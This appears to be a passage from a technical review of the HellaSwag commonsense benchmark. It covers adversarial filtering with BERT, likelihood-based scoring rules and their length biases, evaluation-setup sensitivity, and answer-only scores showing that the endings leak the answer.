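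BERT-Large's drop from 86% on SWAG to 47.3% on HellaSwag is not an independent measurement of its abilities, because BERT-Large helped to choose HellaSwag's wrong endings. Zellers and colleagues replaced distractors that BERT rejected, with the goal of producing a low score. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, makes the general argument with an extreme case. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test made up entirely of its own mistakes, and we would learn almost nothing from that score about how good the model is. He was mainly discussing tests for which people write questions to fool a particular model. HellaSwag is less extreme, because BERT was retrained in every round and human checks followed the filtering, but the same caution applies to BERT's score.

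The procedure also raised the human score. Workers removed endings that had confused other workers, and the researchers kept the contexts on which people did best. Together with the filtering that lowered the models' scores, these steps produced part of the 48-point gap between people and models.

Even so, the gap is evidence that BERT did not judge everyday situations as people do. If it had, it should have been hard to find tens of thousands of endings that people reliably reject and BERT does not. The other models also did badly, though they were not used to choose the endings. ESIM with ELMo fell from 59.2% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag, and BERT-Large still scored highest even though it had been the filter. So the filtering had found endings that were hard for the models of the time in general. GPT's small lead over BERT-Base, a model of about the same size, is harder to interpret. Zellers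 and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right may suit long WikiHow texts, but BERT-Base is also the model most similar to the filter and may make more of the same mistakes.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

If SWAG had taught BERT commonsense inference, that skill should carry over to HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues trained BERT-Large on each dataset and tested it on both, excluding from the tests any video captions that appeared in either training set.

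A BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, 12 points below one trained on HellaSwag. On the WikiHow questions, a kind of text that SWAG does not contain, it scored 28%, barely better than guessing. A model trained on HellaSwag scored about 15 points lower on SWAG than one trained on SWAG, but still well above chance. It scored 69% even on film descriptions, which HellaSwag does not contain.

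Zellers and colleagues concluded that solving SWAG hardly required general commonsense reasoning. The WikiHow result fits this well, since a model that had learned to recognise patterns in the LSTM's endings would do badly when GPT wrote the wrong endings. But transfer from SWAG to HellaSwag is harder than the reverse. SWAG's film descriptions resemble HellaSwag's video captions, while nothing in SWAG resembles WikiHow's two-sentence pieces of advice, and SWAG's wrong endings are easier to reject. Some of the failure on WikiHow may therefore come from the change in style and length.

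### How much the choice of filter matters

HellaSwag was hard for the models of 2019, but stronger ones were sure to follow. Zellers and colleagues couldn't test future models, so they simulated a model stronger than the filter by weakening the filter. They built several versions of the WikiHow questions, each with a different filter and no human checking, and measured how well BERT-Large did on them.

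With endings written by GPT, filtering with SWAG's four small models lowered BERT-Large's score only slightly compared with no filtering, so a strong generator was not enough on its own. When BERT-Base was the filter, BERT-Large scored 63%. BERT-Large has about three times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as BERT-Base but is otherwise very similar.

The researchers found this reassuring because 63% is far below human accuracy, so a stronger model could not solve the questions just by being stronger than the filter. But with BERT-Large as the filter, accuracy on the WikiHow questions before human checking was 41.1%. Using a smaller BERT model as the filter raised accuracy by about 22 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty depended on which BERT model did the filtering. Models soon grew by much more than a factor of three. Zellers and colleagues also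 tried to forecast how much computing power it would take to reach human accuracy on HellaSwag.

### Benchmarks that change with the models

Zellers and colleagues propose that once a model solves HellaSwag, researchers should build another dataset in the same format, using the best generator and filter available by then. They distinguish between a dataset and the task it represents. A model can solve a dataset by using clues that the filter missed, as BERT did with SWAG. Researchers can then use that model as the new filter. If they can still make questions that are easy for people but hard for the model, the model has not solved the task. Zellers and colleagues would say that machines have mastered commonsense inference only when nobody can make such a dataset any more.

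The proposal has a clear advantage over fixed tests because building a new dataset against a successful model helps to show whether its high score on the old one came from common sense or from clues in the data. The format stays the same, so the results remain fairly easy to compare.

But failing to make a hard dataset would not always prove that the task is solved. When Zellers and colleagues filtered the LSTM's endings with BERT-Large, they could not get BERT's accuracy below about 75% because the LSTM was too weak a generator. By their own account, BERT had not mastered the task. A generator that always wrote sensible endings would not work either, because people would have no wrong endings to reject. The method works only while the best generators still make mistakes that people notice and classifiers miss. Zellers and colleagues accept this, and say that the future of such benchmarks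 depends on progress in text generation.

The HellaSwag paper also concedes that a future model might do well on the dataset by picking up on spurious patterns. Another round of filtering against that model "would place us in the same position as we are right now". So the difficulty of a dataset made this way depends on the generator and filter used, and can disappear when better models arrive.

Later experiments show how strong this dependence can be. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models to filter four existing datasets, two on entailment and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They used AFLite, a variant that removes whole questions that are easy for a classifier instead of rewriting endings. Stronger filter models generally made the remaining questions harder for every model, which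 supports the basic idea behind adversarial filtering. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models.

However, the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter model, and almost every model dropped several places when a copy of it was the filter. On the two entailment datasets, where Phang and colleagues had each annotator's label, filtering with stronger models also left more questions on which people had disagreed. Some of those questions may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabeled. On the two commonsense datasets, strong models still tended to rank above weak ones. People also checked HellaSwag's questions after filtering, a safeguard that AFLite lacks.

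Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to the whole approach. They argue that finding questions on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Filtering can remove the questions that test skills the filter model already has, so that the test no longer covers the full task. It also favours models that differ from the filter model. A new model can make just as many mistakes and still score higher, because the dataset contains few questions that would expose them. Bowman and Dahl would rather improve the design, labelling and size of ordinary benchmarks, and keep adversarial tests for occasional competitions.

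Their point about missing skills applies more to methods that delete questions than to HellaSwag, where filtering changed the wrong endings but kept the contexts. Their point about rewarding models for being different from the one used in filtering applies directly to HellaSwag. A model unlike BERT could score higher partly because the distractors were aimed at BERT's weaknesses.

Rebuilding the dataset for each new generation of models would also mean repeating a lot of work. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) and *WinoGrande* (2019) both point out that this kind of filtering requires retraining a model in every round, which takes a lot of computation with a model as large as BERT. It also requires many more candidate endings than the final dataset will use, and Zellers and colleagues needed several rounds of paid human checking.

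HellaSwag's questions still have the endings that GPT wrote and BERT-Large filtered in 2019. Chizhov and colleagues note that GPT was much weaker than today's models and that a dataset built to be hard for BERT-type models may not be relevant to current ones. The first weakness appeared within a year, when Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020) found in *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need* that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, could pick the right ending for about half of HellaSwag's questions without seeing the context and without fine-tuning.

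## How a pretrained language model scores answer options

RoBERTa could answer HellaSwag questions without fine-tuning because a pretrained language model can already estimate how probable a text is. *Likelihood scoring* uses that estimate to select an answer. The evaluator places each option after the context, computes the option's probability with the model, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. The model scores each option separately and does not have to generate any text.

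### Turning an option into a number

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) gives a HellaSwag item about a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The context ends with "She", and the gold answer is "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". To score this ending, the model computes the probability of each word given all the text before it, starting with "gets" after "She", then "the" after "She gets", and so on to the end.

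The product of these probabilities is the probability of the ending, but it quickly becomes too small to handle conveniently. Programs instead add the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the logarithm of the product. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so log-probabilities closer to zero mean more probable text. In natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 1/2 has a log-probability of −0.69, and one with a probability of 1/100 has −4.61.

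Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how their software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, carries out the calculation:

1. Split the context and the option into tokens and join them into one sequence. Leave off the option's last token, because the model does not need to predict anything after it.
2. Run the model once on the sequence. At every position, it gives a probability for each token that could come next.
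3. Ignore the predictions for the context. For each token of the option, read off the log-probability that the model gave it.
4. Add these log-probabilities together.
5. Do the same for the other options and pick the one with the highest score.

Scoring a question with four options takes at most four runs of the model. The procedure involves no randomness, but small rounding differences between computers can change the answer when two options are almost tied. A tokenizer may also split a text differently when it gets the context and the option separately. The harness avoids most such problems by attaching the space between them to the option.

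Likelihood scoring works only if the evaluator can see the model's probabilities. Many companies provide access only to the text their models generate, so evaluators have to ask those models for an answer directly.

### From pronouns to general benchmarks

In 2017, Schwartz and colleagues compared the probabilities of Story Cloze endings using a model trained on stories of the same kind. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, instead used models trained on large collections of books, news and web pages. They tested these models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which has 273 questions about ambiguous pronouns. One asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Trinh and Le replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chose the noun that made the sentence more probable.

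A combination of 14 models got 63.7% right, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system and 50% for guessing. Four of the 14 had trained on web pages that Trinh and Le selected because their wording overlapped with the questions. Without those four, the combination scored 61.5%.

Trinh and Le also found that accuracy depended on which words they counted. One of their models scored 53.8% when they used the probability of the whole sentence and 56.4% when they used only the probability of the words after the inserted noun. The whole-sentence probability includes that of "trophy" or "suitcase" itself, which the model predicts before it reaches the words that show which noun is correct. The gain was only about seven questions, and on a separate set of 60 pronoun questions, using the whole sentence worked better.

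Another advantage of counting only the later words is that the model scores the same words, "is too big", for both answers, so the scored text cannot differ in length or in how common its words are. HellaSwag's four endings are different texts, so evaluators have to decide how to compare them.

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 popularised the idea that a pretrained model could do many tasks if given the right prompt. In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 on more than 20 datasets, and later work followed its method of scoring multiple-choice questions. But according to Biderman and colleagues, the GPT-3 paper explained likelihood scoring only in an appendix, and other researchers later added variations that newcomers had trouble learning about. HellaSwag's original evaluation used fine-tuned models, so there was no official way to score the dataset without fine-tuning.

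### Four scoring rules

Leo Gao compares four rules in EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note from the research group that develops the harness. Let x be the context and y an option with m tokens, y₁ to yₘ, that takes up B bytes of computer storage. The rules are:

- total log-probability: log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)
- mean per token: log P(y | x) / m
- byte-normalised: log P(y | x) / B
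- pointwise mutual information: log P(y | x) − log P(y)

The total log-probability measures how likely the model is to write exactly this option next. The mean per token corrects for length. Perplexity is P^(−1/n), so its logarithm is the mean log-probability with the sign reversed. Choosing the option with the highest mean is therefore the same as choosing the one with the lowest perplexity given the context.

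The mean depends on the tokenizer. Two models that give every text the same probability can still get different means if one splits words into more tokens. According to Gao's note, this is why the harness divides the total by the number of bytes instead. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, so for most English text this is the same as dividing by the number of characters. The harness reports accuracy under the total as "acc" and under the byte-normalised score as "acc_norm".

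Pointwise mutual information measures how much the context raises the option's probability. It requires running the model an extra time to find P(y), the option's probability without the context. Since the model needs something to start from, evaluators give it a start-of-text marker or a neutral phrase such as "Answer:". OpenAI used a version of this rule for GPT-3 on only three groups of questions, and Gao notes that the only reason OpenAI gave was better scores.

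### When the rules disagree

The following example has two options, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Option A | Option B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 5 | 10 | |
| Length in bytes | 25 | 45 | |
| Log-probability without the context | −20 | −22 | |
| Total log-probability with the context | −12 | −18 | A |
| Mean per token | −2.4 | −1.8 | B |
| Byte-normalised | −0.48 | −0.40 | B |
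| Pointwise mutual information | 8 | 4 | A |

The difference of 6 between the totals means that the model assigns A about 400 times the probability of B. The context also raises the probability of A more, by a factor of about 3,000, compared with about 55 for B. But B has twice as many tokens, and they are easier to predict on average, so B scores higher once length is taken into account. Whether the model gets the question right therefore depends on the scoring rule.

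### Length bias

Each additional token multiplies an option's probability by a number below 1, so total probability favours short options. A long ending can make perfect sense and still score lower than a short one because it contains more tokens.

The mean tends to favour long options. The first tokens of an ending are hard to predict because the text could continue in many ways, while later tokens are easier because the earlier ones narrow the possibilities. Suppose the first token of every option has a log-probability of −6 and each later token has −2. An option with 5 tokens has a total of −14 and a mean of −2.8, while one with 10 tokens has a total of −24 and a mean of −2.4. The short option has the higher total and the long one has the higher mean, although neither fits the context better.

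Li and colleagues found that longer answers tended to have higher mean scores on three other commonsense tests, PIQA (everyday physical tasks), Social IQa (social situations) and WinoGrande (a larger set of pronoun questions). In half of HellaSwag's questions, the shortest option is more than 17% shorter than the longest. Chizhov and colleagues found that the total, mean and byte-normalised scores on HellaSwag were all correlated with length, so dividing by bytes does not remove the problem.

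Length also affected which questions a model got right. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Chizhov and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 72% under the mean when the gold answer was the longest option and 59% when it was not. Questions with a long gold answer may also be easier in other ways, which could explain some of this difference.

In HellaSwag, the gold answer is the longest option in 23% of the questions and the shortest in another 23%. Both figures are close to chance, so always choosing the longest option is no better than guessing, as Li and colleagues confirmed. A preference for long endings helps a model on some questions and hurts it on others. Length bias makes scores a less accurate measure of what the model knows about the situations, but it can't explain why models score far above chance.

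### Several wordings for the same answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates another weakness of totals with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may well give a high probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. That leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", which could then lose to "puddle". The paper calls this *surface form competition*, because different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. In another example, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher when the other option is written "U.S. of A.".

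Mutual information reduces this problem because it compares each option's probability in context with its probability without the context. "Whirlpool bath" is rare in general, so even a low probability after the question can be a large increase. Holtzman and colleagues found that probabilities with no preceding text were unreliable, so they measured P(y) after a short phrase typical of the task, such as "because". With the largest GPT-3 model, this version had the best or joint-best score on 10 of 16 tests.

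They then tried to remove the competition altogether by reversing the questions in COPA. One question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM, and GPT-3 wrongly gave "it was crowded" the higher probability. In the reversed version, the prompt is "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the evaluator compares the probability of "the bar closed" after each. The scored words are identical, as in Trinh and Le's method, and GPT-3 got the question right. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original question but left it at about −12 in the reversed one.

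Holtzman and colleagues concluded that surface form competition was the main reason the total and the mean did worse than mutual information. The overall results support this less clearly than the example does. If competition had been lowering the total's accuracy, reversing the questions should have raised it. It did for four of the eight model sizes, but made no difference for one and lowered accuracy for three, including the largest, where it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed questions sound less natural, which may have hidden a benefit.

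Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the competition cannot matter. They define its size as

Σ (P(all wordings of the option | x) − P(the option as written | x))

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.6, the other 0.3, and all remaining texts 0.1. Even if every one of those remaining texts meant the same as the second option, its total would reach only 0.4, and the first option would still win. In general, the competition can't change the answer if the probability of all unlisted texts is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

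This guarantee is useful for short answers but not for HellaSwag. The exact wording of a two-sentence ending is extremely improbable even if the ending is sensible, so nearly all the probability is on texts that are not among the options.

### The best rule for HellaSwag

Mutual information did well on most of the tests in *Surface Form Competition* but poorly on HellaSwag. The table gives the accuracy of four sizes of GPT-3 without fine-tuning on the dataset.

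| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Total | Mean per token | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 34.5% | 41.4% | 34.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 40.8% | 53.5% | 40.0% |
| 13 billion | 48.8% | 66.2% | 45.8% |
| 175 billion | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Scoring by the mean worked best at every model size, and its advantage grew with size. The 13-billion-parameter model scored higher with the mean than a model 13 times its size scored with the total.

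Holtzman and colleagues examined the questions and concluded that HellaSwag depends more on whether an ending is coherent in itself than on how well it matches the context. If this is right, mutual information does badly because it subtracts the signal that distinguishes the gold answer, since a human-written ending is more probable than a garbled one even without the context.

Most of the 24-point gap between the mean and mutual information comes from the mean's division by length, not from this effect. Mutual information is the total minus the option's log-probability without the context, so the total is the fairer comparison. Those two rules differ by only about 4 points for the largest model.

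It is not entirely clear why dividing by length works so well. Holtzman and colleagues mention the possibility that language models give slightly too much probability to irrelevant words at every step, which penalises long texts unfairly. Another possibility is that length roughly indicates how improbable an option is in general, so dividing by it has much the same effect as using mutual information. The second explanation does not fit HellaSwag, where the two rules gave very different results.

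### Changing the score without changing the model

Li and colleagues measured how much the score of one model with about 7 billion parameters could change when they varied the scoring rule, the prompt format, and whether they scored only the option or the context as well.

| Test | Worst setup | Best setup |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50.8% | 70.5% |
| PIQA | 62.5% | 78.7% |
| Social IQa | 43.9% | 48.5% |
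| WinoGrande | 59.7% | 62.0% |

The 19.7-point difference on HellaSwag was unrelated to how much common sense the model had. The scoring rule mattered most, and the mean generally gave the highest scores. Li and colleagues changed one kind of choice at a time, so an untested combination might have produced a larger difference.

All four HellaSwag options share the same context, so scoring the context along with each option adds the same number to every total log-probability and leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the answer when the evaluator uses the mean log-probability, because dividing by the combined length of context and option makes differences in length between the options count for less.

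Evaluators can also show the model all the options, labelled A to D, and compare the probabilities of the letters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, calls this the multiple-choice format and calls scoring each option separately the *cloze* format. The choice of format can matter more than the scoring rule. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, scored 38.0% in the cloze format and 26.6%, close to guessing, in the multiple-choice format. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% in the cloze format and 81.3% in the multiple-choice format. A weak model may know something about the subject but be unable to connect an answer with its letter, while a strong model benefits from comparing the options.

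HellaSwag is less sensitive to this choice because language models already work by continuing text. Gu and colleagues tested 15 pretrained models and reported the better of each model's cloze and letter scores. On HellaSwag, they reported the cloze score for every model, so letters never did better. Chizhov and colleagues got mixed results with two larger models fine-tuned to follow instructions. When they showed all four endings and asked for the number of the best one, Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 84% to 92%, while OLMo 2 32B fell from 87% to 86%.

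Published scores often come without these details. Gu and colleagues collected six published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 7B, which ranged from 43.2% to 53.7%. A difference between two developers' scores may therefore come from their evaluation setups rather than their models.

### Current guidance

OLMES tries to solve this problem by standardizing the whole setup. For HellaSwag, it specifies the same 1,000 of the 10,042 validation questions and the same five worked examples for every model. The cloze version omits labels such as "Question:" to keep the task close to ordinary text prediction. OLMES tests each model in both formats and uses the better score.

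For the cloze format, OLMES divides the log-probability of each HellaSwag answer option by the option's number of characters. Gu and colleagues compared this method with using the total log-probability, the mean per token and mutual information. Dividing by characters gave all 15 models their highest HellaSwag scores. They chose mutual information for ARC-Challenge and two other tests whose answers often contain unusual words, such as "whirlpool bath".

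In the 2026 revision of *Lessons from the Trenches*, Biderman and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their code and exact prompts, avoid copying scores from other papers, and report the uncertainty in their results, but they do not prescribe one rule for every test. When evaluators disagree about how to run a test, the harness prioritizes the method that model developers commonly use. This makes new results easier to compare with old ones, but a method's popularity does not show that it measures common sense well.

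The same is true of choosing a rule because it gives the highest scores. Gu and colleagues thought this would be wrong for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Dividing by characters slightly raised some models' scores only because "yes" has one more letter than "no", so they used the total instead.

On HellaSwag, too, a high score may not reflect the intended skill, because the rules that work best also reward endings that are probable even without the context. A fixed rule of this kind is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions. To measure common sense, Li and colleagues recommend either using mutual information or using the mean and reporting how much it exceeds the score without the context.

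## Scoring the answers with the question removed

To score an option without its context, the model computes the likelihood of the option's text alone. With per-token averaging, an option y with m tokens scores log P(y) / m instead of log P(y | x) / m, where x is the context. In the HellaSwag item about the dog and the bath, the model computes how probable "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again" is without the text about the woman, the bucket and the dog's attempts to escape. The *answer-only score* is the percentage of items on which this method picks the gold answer.

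### What a sound test should give

Li and colleagues write that, ideally, all the options would be equally probable without the question, so that the answer-only score would be close to chance. Equal probability is a stricter condition than necessary. "Cup" is a more common word than "whirlpool bath", but a model that scores it higher for that reason gains no accuracy if common words are no more likely than rare ones to be the gold answer. A sound test only requires that the wording of the options give no hint about which one is gold. With k options, whichever one the model picks is then gold with probability 1/k, so no method that reads only the options can beat chance.

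An answer-only score above chance shows that the wording of the answers gives hints about which one is correct, provided the gap is too large to be luck. On HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions, guessing would score within about 0.9 percentage points of 25% nineteen times out of twenty. On smaller tests, the margin is two or three points.

An ending-only classifier, like the BERT model that scored 74.8% on SWAG's endings, also runs without the context, but it is first trained on labelled endings from the same dataset. Answer-only scoring skips this training, so it can only use clues that a general model already detects.

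High answer-only accuracy under likelihood scoring is a problem for zero-shot testing in particular, because any good pretrained model can use the same clue without seeing the training questions. Accuracy at chance is weaker evidence that a dataset is clean than the same result from a trained classifier. If gold answers contained slightly more rare words than distractors, a classifier could learn to look for rare words, while likelihood scoring would count those words against the gold answer. Answer-only accuracy well below chance would be a sign of this kind of flaw.

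### Why a model can prefer human-written endings

A model's *loss* on a text is the log-probability with the sign reversed, so a more probable text has a lower loss. Suppose a generator writes each possible text y with probability q(y), and another model, the scorer, gives it probability p(y). The scorer's average loss on the generator's texts is

−Σ q(y) log p(y) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The equation follows from writing log p(y) as log q(y) − log (q(y)/p(y)) and splitting the sum in two. The first part, H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y), is the *entropy* of the generator, which is high if its output is unpredictable. The second, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log (q(y)/p(y)), is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It measures how poorly the scorer's probabilities match the generator's, and is zero if they match perfectly and positive otherwise.

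The same equation holds for human text. If people write each text with probability h(y), the scorer's average loss on their texts is H(h) + KL(h‖p). Human text is therefore more probable on average when

H(h) + KL(h‖p) < H(q) + KL(q‖p)

Pretraining lowers the left side. The model trains on human text, whose variety is fixed, so it can reduce its loss only by reducing KL(h‖p). Pretraining doesn't directly reduce KL(q‖p) for a weaker generator. If that generator often writes things that people would not, a scorer that has learned human writing well will assign its texts low probability.

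The generator's training also tends to make the right side large. Training minimises KL(h‖q), which rises steeply if the generator assigns almost no probability to something people write, but much less if it spreads a little probability over nonsense. Sampling freely from the generator therefore produces some nonsense.

The following example uses invented numbers. There are only three possible endings, A, B and C, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02.

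| Source of the endings | How often it writes A, B, C | Entropy | Divergence from the scorer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Generator, sampling freely | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.95 | 0.37 | 1.32 |
| Generator, always choosing A | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

When the generator samples freely, its endings have a much higher loss than human ones, so the scorer ranks the human endings higher. The order reverses if the generator always writes the most probable ending, because people sometimes choose a less common option.

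### How decoding changes the gap

Holtzman and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 Large shows both outcomes. The model both generated and scored the text, so the divergence was zero for freely sampled text, leaving only the entropy.

| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|
| Free sampling | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling from the top 95% of the probability | 13.13 |
| People | 12.38 |
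| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 |
| Beam search | 1.48 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower values mean more probable text. GPT-2 assigned higher probability to human writing than to its own unrestricted samples. Lowering the sampling *temperature* below 1 shifts probability towards words that were already likely, and a temperature of 0.9 was enough to make machine text more probable than human text. If a test's distractors were generated with beam search, likelihood scoring would tend to choose them, and the answer-only score would probably fall below chance.

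HellaSwag's generator sampled at random rather than choosing the most probable text. For the WikiHow endings, it discarded only the least likely 2% of the probability mass, compared with 5% in the nucleus-sampling row. Scoring the endings with a different, stronger model also adds a divergence between scorer and generator that was absent from the GPT-2 experiment.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), by several of the researchers behind HellaSwag, used a model called Grover to write news articles. Human articles had lower perplexity than freely sampled ones, and the gap widened as the articles went on. One cause is *exposure bias*: a model trains only on text by people, so after writing something odd it continues from a passage unlike its training data, and the next words tend to be odder still. Sampling only from the most likely words that together made up 96% of the probability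 at each step narrowed the gap and slowed its growth.

Cutting off the unlikely words leaves a different trace, because people do use them. If a model's probabilities are accurate, each token a person writes has a 98% chance of being in the top 98% of the probability. A human ending of 41 tokens, the WikiHow average, therefore stays entirely within that range only about 44% of the time, while a generator with that cut-off always stays within it. A trained detector can use the missing rare words as a clue, but likelihood scoring can't, because a rare word makes the human ending less probable.

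The Grover experiments also show that detection depends heavily on the relative strength of the detector and the generator. When judging articles one at a time, a detector with 1.5 billion parameters correctly labelled 99.8% as human or machine-written when the generator had 124 million parameters. With the sizes swapped, accuracy was 71.3%. GPT, which wrote HellaSwag's distractors, was about as large as the smaller Grover model, and today's models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. The comparison with HellaSwag is indirect, because detectors learn from labelled examples and an answer-only scorer does not.

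### Why filtering makes the outcome uncertain

The inequality applies to random samples from each source, but HellaSwag's distractors were not a random sample of GPT's endings. The filtering first kept endings that BERT-Large misclassified as human-written, which should favour probable text. Crowd workers then removed those that made too much sense, which should favour improbable text. The equation still holds if q stands for the distractors left after both steps, but nobody knows the entropy of that collection or its divergence from a given scorer, so the theory can't predict whether the human endings or the distractors will receive higher probability on average.

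The derivation also concerns averages over many texts, while accuracy depends on single items. A few very improbable distractors can raise the average loss a lot without affecting most questions. To get a HellaSwag item right, the model has to rank the gold answer above all three distractors, after an adjustment for length. The derivation gives a good reason to expect a leak, but the size of the leak has to be measured.

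### Gopher on four commonsense tests

Tamborrino and colleagues had tested RoBERTa without the context in 2020, but Li and colleagues made the first systematic comparison, using four tests and six model sizes. The largest model was Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 language model with 280 billion parameters. Li and colleagues used the mean per token for both scores and gave the models no worked examples. Gopher's developers had removed documents from its training data that overlapped heavily with the tests.

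The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores and does not appear in the paper. It is the answer-only score minus chance, divided by the full score minus chance.

| Test | Chance | Answer only | With the context | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 59% |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 76% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 4% |
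| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 18% |

Gopher scored 79.1% on HellaSwag with the situations included, but it more than doubled the chance score when it saw only the endings. Well over half of its advantage over guessing was therefore available from the endings alone, which makes the 79.1% weaker evidence of common sense than it appears.

PIQA did even worse on this measure. It asks how to achieve an everyday goal and offers two solutions, both written by people, so a high answer-only score does not require machine-written distractors. The inequality applies to any two sources of text, including people describing what works and people describing what does not. For the goal of making Halloween lanterns, the gold answer is to draw ghost faces on empty milk bottles and put a candle in each. That is sensible even without the goal. A wrong solution that would not work for any purpose can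 also look wrong without the goal.

Li and colleagues describe the answer-only scores on WinoGrande and Social IQa as similar to random guessing. This is right for WinoGrande, where guessing could easily produce a score of 50.8% on 1,267 questions. On Social IQa's 1,954 questions, the score of 36.3% is three percentage points above chance, slightly more than guessing would usually produce, and all six models scored between 35.5% and 36.9%. The wording of Social IQa's answers probably gives a slight clue to which one is correct.

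The share and the gap between the two scores can give different impressions. The context added 22.1 points on HellaSwag and 20.3 on WinoGrande, so the tests look almost equally good if judged by the gap alone. But the WinoGrande score of 71.1% consists of chance plus what the context added, while the HellaSwag score of 79.1% includes another 32 points that did not require the context. The answer-only score also limits how large the gap can be. Gopher scored 73.2% on PIQA from the answers alone, so the context could add at most 26.8 points.

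These tests are still in use. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, scored 23 models on all four by length-normalised likelihood.

### The effect of model size

Six models trained on the same data gave the following HellaSwag scores. The last column is calculated in the same way as before.

| Parameters | Answer only | With the context | Points added by the context | Share kept |
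|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8% | 28.0% | 2.2 | 27% |
| 117 million | 29.2% | 33.5% | 4.3 | 49% |
| 417 million | 35.6% | 44.1% | 8.5 | 55% |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2% | 56.7% | 13.5 | 57% |
| 7.1 billion | 50.4% | 69.5% | 19.1 | 57% |
| 280 billion | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 | 59% |

The smallest model scores close to chance in both columns, so its share means little. From 417 million parameters upwards, the share hardly changes. Larger models are better both at using the context and at picking the gold answer without it, and the two abilities improve at about the same rate.

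From the smallest model to the largest, the full score rose by 51.1 points and the answer-only score by 31.2, so much of the improvement appears even without the context. Li and colleagues conclude that a higher HellaSwag score does not necessarily mean better commonsense reasoning. The pattern also fits the theory, since a model that predicts human writing better should assign lower probability to a weak generator's endings.

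On WinoGrande, the full score rose from 51.3% to 71.1% while the answer-only score stayed between 48.5% and 52.4%, so better guessing from the answers can't explain the improvement. On PIQA, the share was already 81% for the smallest model and stayed above 70% at every size.

### Newer models without the prompt

In *What the HellaSwag?*, the original version of their paper, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) repeated the check with ten newer models, eight with 1 to 2 billion parameters and two with 32 billion. They compared each model's choices on the full items with its choices after they removed the context and the activity label, such as "Roof shingle removal". They kept any opening words the item gave for the ending's sentence, such as "He".

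The table shows four of the ten models under likelihood scoring. Each accuracy without the prompt is the sum of two figures in the paper, and the shares are again calculated.

| Model | With the prompt | Without the prompt | Same choice both times | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 42% | 32% | 65% | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 62% | 71% | 63% |
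| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% | 74% | 65% |

Both 32-billion-parameter models beat Gopher with and without the prompt, although Gopher is almost nine times larger. Their shares are also slightly higher than Gopher's. Over four years, HellaSwag scores rose without becoming more dependent on the context.

On average, about 68% of choices stayed the same when the prompt was removed. This average counts wrong choices as well as right ones, and includes two further runs in which the 32-billion-parameter models saw all the options at once. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same wrong answer with and without the prompt on 39% of the questions, and the same right answer on 26%. Chizhov and colleagues take such repeated errors as evidence that memorisation of test questions is not the main explanation, since a model that had memorised the answers should not keep choosing the same wrong ones.

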